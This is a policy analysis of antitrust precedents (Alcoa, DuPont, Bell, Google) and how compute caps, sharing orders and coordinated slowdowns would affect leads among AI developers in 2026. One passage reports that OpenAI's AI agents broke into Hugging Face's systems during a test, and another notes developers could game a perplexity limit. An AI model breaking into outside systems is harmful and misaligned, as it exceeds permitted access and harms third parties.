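The court never broke up Alcoa's American business, and the war did more than the judgment to end its monopoly. Smith, a business historian, notes in a presentation that the government financed the doubling of American aluminium capacity between 1941 and 1943, and that new producers entered the industry. After the war the government transferred many of its plants to Reynolds and Kaiser, and by 1950 Alcoa had only about half of the country's capacity.

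### DuPont: when expansion was lawful

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, was much more favourable to expansion in 1980. *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1980) describes how the chemical company DuPont tried to capture most of the growth in demand for titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and paper. In 1972 DuPont had about 30% of the American market and a cheaper process than its rivals. It estimated its return on investment in the business that year at 29%, and its competitors' returns at between 3% and 12%.

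DuPont aimed for 56% of the market by 1980 and thought it might reach 65% by 1985. It enlarged its existing plants and built a large new one at De Lisle, Mississippi. The FTC found that DuPont, which had a cost advantage over its competitors, also set prices to raise money for its own expansion and leave them with too little money for theirs.

The FTC's staff lawyers accused DuPont of attempting to monopolise the market. Such a charge requires three things:

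- a specific intent to control prices or destroy competition;
- conduct that unfairly excludes competitors;
- a dangerous probability of success.

The lawyers accepted that no single part of DuPont's plan was unlawful but argued that the plan as a whole made sense only if it ended in a monopoly. They calculated that DuPont would earn $387 million more between 1975 and 1992 than if it maintained its position.

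The Commission agreed that DuPont was probably close enough to monopoly power to meet the third requirement, but dismissed the case because it found DuPont's conduct reasonable. Nobody had shown that DuPont sold below cost. The new plant was no larger than efficient production and expected demand justified, and DuPont's announcements about it were not misleading. The Commission also saw no duty for DuPont to license the process to competitors, and feared that imposing one would discourage innovation. It accepted that blocking aggressive competition that was based on efficiency would be a mistake "even if monopoly is a possible result".

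Washington Monthly's *Stuck on Baltic Place* (1979) mocked the FTC for bringing a complaint that treated cost-cutting as an offence and large, high-cost competitors such as Gulf+Western as its victims.

The cases differ partly because Alcoa had been a monopolist for decades, while DuPont started with less than a third of its market. DuPont's lawyers also had better evidence. The FTC pointed out that Hand's opinion contained no information about economies of scale at Alcoa's plants and no analysis of whether the new capacity matched demand estimates. The law had also changed. By 1980 courts had found most of IBM's contested price cuts and design changes reasonable, even assuming IBM was a monopolist. Alcoa might have done better under the FTC's approach, since it too had built plants for demand that materialised.

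### What the present rule means for an AI developer

American courts now usually start from *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), in which the Supreme Court held that a company breaks the law if it has monopoly power and gained or kept it wilfully, rather than through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court added that simply having a monopoly and charging monopoly prices is lawful. It also warned that forcing companies to share what makes them successful can reduce everyone's incentive to invest. European law likewise permits a dominant position but forbids abusing it.

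A developer that becomes dominant by spending its earnings on chips and research therefore does not break the law merely by growing. No developer is clearly dominant yet. Anthropic had about 63% of the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Hand would have doubted that such a share was enough for a monopoly, and counting Google and other developers would lower it. It would also matter how a court treated models distilled from the leader's. Like recycled aluminium, these come partly from the leader's earlier output, but Anthropic has much less control over how many others make than Alcoa had over the supply of recycled metal.

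Even if a developer were dominant, a regulator would need evidence of more than growth, such as exclusive contracts that keep chips from competitors. DuPont's defence would help a developer that ordered compute to meet expected demand, especially one already turning customers away. It would help much less if the developer reserved chips or memory it had no realistic plan to use.

Operating losses wouldn't prove that a developer was using low prices to drive out competitors. American courts ask whether the price is below a suitable measure of cost, and whether the company could later recover its losses by charging more. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic charged customers far more than it cost to serve them, but lost money because of research and other expenses. OpenAI's much larger losses could have a similar explanation, but the company hasn't published accounts detailed enough to tell.

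### What happened when Bell had to share its patents

In January 1949 the government sued AT&T, which controlled most of America's telephone network through the Bell System. Bell bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, which had over 90% of that market. The government wanted to separate the two companies, but the Defense Department lobbied against a break-up because it considered Bell vital to national defence. The settlement of January 1956, a consent decree, left Bell intact but barred it from other industries and made it license all its existing patents free of charge.

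The decree covered 7,820 patents, 1.3% of all American patents then in force. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measured its effect by comparing these patents with closely matched ones from other companies. If more inventors built on Bell's technology after the decree, later patents should have cited Bell's more often, relative to the matched patents.

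Citations to Bell's patents increased, but only outside telecommunications. In a working paper of the same title, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) estimated the increase at 17% over the first five years, or about 1,000 extra citations, roughly one for every eight of Bell's patents. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, and about 6% among large, old companies. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later called the lawsuit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry.

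The study found no increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry the government had meant to open to competition. Competitors could now use Bell's patents, but Bell's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that compulsory licensing by itself doesn't help competitors who can't reach customers.

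Bell's follow-on innovation declined, but by less than other companies' increased. This is only weak evidence that a sharing order would do little harm to investment at an AI developer, because Bell was a regulated monopoly whose permitted prices were meant to give it a steady return on its investment. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such protection, and their investors expect to be paid for the risk that a model fails.

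How widely a technology spreads may depend less on the price of a licence than on whether everyone can get one on known terms. AT&T began licensing its transistor patents on standard terms in 1952, while the antitrust lawsuit against it was still pending. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that use of the transistor then spread much faster, and that a later cut in royalties did not speed it up further. A court might therefore be able to spread a technology widely and still let its inventor charge for it.

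Anyone could read Bell's patents, so the decree only had to give permission to use them. An AI developer's training methods are mostly unpublished, so a court would have to order the developer to write them down, and it would have little way to check whether the developer had left out the most useful parts.

### Google's search data

The Justice Department's case against Google concerned a loop much like the one in AI. Google uses data on which results people click to improve its search results, and better results attract more searches and advertising. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined. He accepted that Google had built an excellent product, but ruled that it had broken the law by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default search engine. These payments, which totaled $26.3 billion in 2021, kept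 rivals from gaining the users and data they needed to improve.

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its web index and search usage data, but not its advertising data. Google must also supply them with search results for a limited period while they build their own systems, and can't make exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, because companies such as OpenAI had money and technology to compete with Google that older search engines had lacked.

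Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing during the appeal. The Justice Department and most of the states involved cross-appealed in February. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires Google to share search data on fair terms. In January 2026, the European Commission gave itself six months to specify how Google must share the data and whether providers of AI chatbots qualify to receive it.

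A remedy can also hurt a follower. In the same case, the Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would harm its ability to compete, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. At the time, Anthropic was far smaller than OpenAI and relied heavily on Google's money and chips.

### What an AI developer could be made to share

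A court or legislature could require a leading developer to share several things, with very different results:

| Shared with competitors | Effect on the lead | Effect on the incentive to invest | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Speeds up rivals' research but gives them no chips or weights | Small if they pay a fair price and can't distil the model | Developer keeps its safeguards and can block abuse |
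| Weights | Ends the lead in that model for rivals with enough chips | Large if the model is new | Nobody can recall a leaked copy, and users can remove safeguards |
| Research results | Helps rivals build later models too | Probably the largest | Secrets could spread beyond the intended recipients |
| Compute | Narrows the ratio directly | Discourages ordering capacity early | Low risk if customers' data stays separate |

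Developers already sell access to most of their models, so an order to provide access would matter mainly if a leader kept its best model for its own researchers or refused to serve competitors. In those cases, the order could prevent the leader from being the only company with AI good enough to speed up AI research. The terms would need to specify whether customers may train their own models on the model's answers, since allowing this would legalise distillation.

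An order to share a model's weights helps rivals only if it comes before they catch up. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns an extra $2 billion a month until a rival matches it. If that takes four months, the developer makes a profit of $2 billion. If a court makes it hand over the weights after two months, it loses $2 billion, so a developer that expected such an order wouldn't build the model. An order after six months wouldn't reduce the developer's profit, but it wouldn't help rivals either, because they would already have an equally good model.

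The same conflict applies to research results, except that rivals can't always discover these by themselves. Sharing them could therefore shorten a lead that rests on secret methods, but it would also help every recipient advance faster, which could be dangerous if safety measures can't keep up. A narrower order might cover only safety research, which would harm the leader less but do little to shorten its lead.

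An order to share compute directly reduces the ratio of the leader's compute to a follower's. If the leader has 2 units and must rent 0.2 to a follower with 1, the ratio falls from 2:1 to 1.5:1. But if the leader's compute then grows 3x a year and the follower's 2.5x, the ratio returns to 2:1 in about 19 months, because a single transfer doesn't change what makes the leader grow faster. Cloud companies own much of the leader's compute, so a court would have to alter their contracts or make them reserve capacity for smaller customers.

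The Bell decree suggests that an order should cover whatever the follower lacks. Free patents did little for telephone makers that couldn't sell to Bell, and model weights would likewise do little for a developer without chips. A developer whose methods were years out of date would gain little from chips, although the companies now near the frontier aren't that far behind.

### Investigations of cloud companies' AI partnerships

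Competition authorities have so far paid more attention to AI developers' investors than to the developers' own growth. In January 2024 the FTC demanded information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A year later, its staff reported that the deals gave the cloud companies some rights to revenue, consultation or control, and required the developers to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for the developers to change suppliers and could expose sensitive information to a competitor. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In late 2024 the FTC separately began a broad investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses.

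The European Commission concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so it could not review the partnership as a merger. It went on asking about exclusive terms. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined five deals:

| Deal | CMA decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Outside merger rules |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Within merger rules, cleared |
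| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Outside merger rules |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Outside merger rules |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Outside merger rules |

Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology. The CMA treated this as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought the company. The merger rules did not apply to the other deals, because either the investor gained too little new influence or the developer was too small in Britain.

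None of these reviews blocked a deal, which probably helped competition between developers because Amazon and Google were funding a follower. Such investments would deserve more suspicion if they gave a cloud company control of a leader or kept a follower from using other suppliers. OpenAI loosened its ties to Microsoft by negotiation, and in October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's computing capacity.

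### Can a case finish before the lead has changed?

The Alcoa trial produced so much evidence that TIME's *ALUMINUM* called it the longest in American history, with a record of 58,000 pages. Courts have become somewhat faster, but AI developers grow far more quickly than Alcoa did. Suppose that a leader has twice its follower's compute when a case begins, and that theirs then grow 3x and 2.5x a year:

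| Case | Start and decision | Length | 2:1 lead becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa, appeal ruling | April 1937 to March 1945 | 7.9 years | 8.4:1 |
| Bell, consent decree | January 1949 to January 1956 | 7.0 years | 7.2:1 |
| DuPont, dismissal | April 1978 to October 1980 | 2.5 years | 3.2:1 |
| Google search, remedy ruling | October 2020 to September 2025 | 4.9 years | 4.9:1 |
| CMA review of Microsoft and OpenAI | December 2023 to March 2025 | 1.2 years | 2.5:1 |

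Appeals and remedies take even longer. The aluminium case, *United States v. Alcoa*, was still before a judge in the Southern District of New York in 1957, twenty years after it began.

A slow case can also end up targeting a company that no longer leads. The US government sued IBM in January 1969 and dropped the case in January 1982, five months after IBM launched the personal computer that other companies soon copied. The lead among AI developers changes far more quickly, as when Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026. If a judge in 2029 ordered the company that led in 2024 to share its technology, the order might help a company that had already overtaken it.

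Long cases can still affect companies before they end. AT&T began licensing the transistor four years before its decree, and a developer under investigation may avoid exclusive contracts or acquisitions that would look bad in court. Authorities can also issue temporary orders. In July 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a case about Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp, and by December it had ordered Meta to suspend new terms that would have kept rival chatbots off the service. Over those roughly five months, the lead in the table would have grown only from 2:1 to about 2.2:1.

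A temporary order works best when the authority can identify a specific contract or rule and suspend it. When a company grows by reinvesting its earnings, there is no such contract or rule to suspend. To act in time against a lead built this way, a government would probably need a law that applied automatically above a certain size, as the Digital Markets Act does for large online platforms.

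## Caps on compute and agreements to slow down

A rule about compute can take effect as soon as a training run passes a certain size, so a government doesn't have to win a long court case first. How the rule affects one developer's lead depends on which developers it restricts.

### Thresholds, ceilings and limits on the leader

The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold that adds costs for developers but doesn't cap how much compute they use. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 calculations must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It may then train a model ten times as large under the same duties.

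Under a common ceiling, no developer may train above a certain size, but a limit on the leader alone leaves its rivals free to grow. A leader that pauses voluntarily while others continue is in much the same position as one that is limited alone, and so is the leading economy under "full-stack denial" in Sytsma's simulations.

Suppose the leader has four times the follower's training compute, and without a limit the two would grow 3x and 2.5x a year. If the limit equals the leader's present compute, the follower reaches it in ln 4 / ln 2.5 = 1.51 years, or about 18 months:

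| Rule | Leader to follower at the start | After 18 months | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | 4:1 | 5.3:1 | 6.9:1 |
| Common ceiling | 4:1 | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| Limit on the leader alone | 4:1 | 1:1 | 1:3.9 |

A higher cap takes longer to work. If the cap is ten times the leader's present compute, the leader reaches it after 2.1 years, when its lead is 5.9:1. The follower takes four years to reach it.

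If both developers slowed their compute growth to 1.5x a year, with no cap, the ratio of their compute would stay at 4:1 and the leader's time lead would grow from 18 months to 41.

### A draft treaty with a number

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require supervision of those above 10^22. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10^23 operations. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these limits and press other countries to join. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility, where inspectors could check its use. The treaty would also ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder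 to enforce.

This ceiling is far below the frontier. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train in 2024, more than three times the limit, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per training token. The draft would preserve access to current AI applications, so a leader could keep selling its existing model while followers were barred from training one as large. The treaty would therefore tend to preserve the existing order of developers. A ceiling can let followers catch up only if it is at or above the leader's current position.

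### What a ceiling leaves free to widen

Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same compute. In the earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Suppose the follower improves at that rate and the leader's secret methods improve 4x a year. When the follower reaches the compute ceiling after 18 months, the leader still gets 1.7 times as much as the follower from the same compute. About 2.4 years later, the leader's effective lead is back at 4:1.

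OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit in November 2026 that would count such improvements. It would use log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores, where lower is better, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model that scored about 0.76 began solving long-standing problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on limits that nobody crosses until they have better ways to monitor AI.

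The scores are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models each have a total score of 70 on a passage, they predict it equally well, but one that splits it into 100 tokens averages 0.70 per token and one that splits it into 130 averages 0.54. Developers could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, which would spoil its score on ordinary text. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than none.

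Perplexity also reflects only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress came from later training and from reasoning. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level would have done little to slow OpenAI during those years.

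A ceiling on training compute does not limit the compute used to serve customers. In the 4:1 example, if the leader's other compute grows 3x a year and the follower's grows 2.5x, the leader has 5.3 times as much when their largest training runs become equal. It can serve more customers, spend more compute on each answer and run more AI systems that do research. It also collects more revenue and user data. Anthropic would have a strong reason to expand these uses, because most of its contracts require it to pay for chips whether or not it can train on them.

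The uncapped compute matters most if the cap is temporary. The leader could start moving chips from serving customers to training on the day a government lifted the cap, and could rebuild its lead within months.

### Do caps protect incumbents?

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is suspicious of AI companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he says they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's proposals. David Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext for a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

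The objection is strongest against licences and mandatory audits, which cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. Compliance costing $100 million a year would take 0.15% of revenue at a company earning $68 billion a year, Anthropic's pace in the third quarter, and 20% at one earning $500 million. California's SB 53 partly avoids this by applying its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Amodei also wants to exempt companies far from the frontier. With these exemptions, a growing follower would start to bear the extra costs just as it became a serious competitor.

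A cap on training compute set at the leader's level doesn't restrict a newcomer until it has caught up, so the objection is much weaker in that case. But a government could also cap the industry's total compute and hand out permits. If it based them on past use, the leader would receive four times as many permits as the follower, and the law would preserve its 4:1 lead.

### Who slowed down in 2026

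None of the main steps in 2026 set a common ceiling:

| Step | Whom it bound | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Nobody | Asked for tools to slow development later |
| OpenAI's training pause, summer | OpenAI | Stopped some reinforcement learning |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Let outside evaluators into the company |
| OpenAI's halt of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Stopped the planned release |
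| White House accord, September | Six companies, voluntarily | Promised internal controls and outside audits |
| Anthropic's training delay, November | Anthropic | Postponed its next large training run |

More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to the letter, competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, even though both would prefer a joint slowdown.

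OpenAI slowed down first, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra. The company released GPT-6 Astra in September but halted its successor, GPT-6.1, later that month because of safety concerns.

The halt may have helped Anthropic take first place on Epoch's index in November, since OpenAI needed about seven weeks to release GPT-6.2 instead. But first place often changes hands even when no developer has paused. The halt doesn't explain Anthropic's lead in revenue, which began before the July incident.

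In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slower pace in three steps. He committed Anthropic only to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. He left limits on progress to coordination between companies in democratic countries, and then between governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that this let others check Anthropic's work but didn't commit it to slowing down alone. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, but according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither company has given them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

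Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord later that month. It treated the leading American developers alike, but it would not change who was ahead, because it had no legal force, set no limit on compute and did not include Chinese developers.

Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and may wait longer if its safety and security still fall short, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Six weeks is between a third and two-thirds of the two to four months that rivals have usually needed to match OpenAI's records. The delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because its small-scale research continues and could improve the run when it starts. Anthropic had also released two frontier models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, earlier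 in November. In early December, it was too soon to see any effect of the delay on the ranking of developers.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before a model that raises the frontier can help build the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The effect on a lead would depend on how the law defined a new frontier model. If only models better than everyone else's had to wait, a follower that matched the leader could use its own model immediately, and the wait could cancel most of a three-month lead. If every large improvement on a company's own previous model counted, leader and follower would both have to wait.

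Chinese competition limits how long American developers can slow down by themselves. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei estimates Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. Amodei wants to preserve that lead through export controls on chips, which would restrict Chinese developers' compute while American developers slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing described Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook".

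### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

A company can lawfully slow down by itself, but competitors that agree to slow down may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Section 1 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even when none of the companies has a monopoly.

Holland & Knight explain that American courts treat price-fixing and agreements solely to restrict output as illegal in themselves, and a good motive is unlikely to protect the companies. Courts judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to "collectively slow capability development" sounds like a restriction on output. A joint safety project in which each company sets its own timetable is much easier to defend.

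The companies' finances show why a court might be suspicious. If Anthropic and its rivals had agreed to halve their training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, Anthropic could have used almost $3 billion of compute to serve customers instead, without worrying that a competitor would release a better model. Customers would have waited longer for improvements, and prices might have stayed higher.

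Antitrust lawyers disagree about how a court would rule on an agreement to slow down. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe. He relies on a doctrine that allows restrictions needed for a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers hurt their case by describing the slowdown itself as the goal. Common safety standards also carry a legal risk. European regulators fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

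*Coordinated pausing*, an early proposal by Alaga and Schuett, would have a developer pause certain work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and have other developers pause too. The leader would probably fail first because it has the most capable model, but its rivals would also have to stop, so its lead would survive. Lawfare considers coordinated pausing a hard case under antitrust law.

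Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials doubt that safety work needs a special exemption, and that they cite a 2014 policy statement that allows competitors to share technical information about cyberattacks. But that statement doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on when to train or release a model.

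A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Just Security notes that such reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent problem and about as long as a typical lead between developers. A cap set by law would avoid most of the difficulty, because companies can obey it without an agreement with each other. American antitrust law also generally lets competitors lobby together for such a law.
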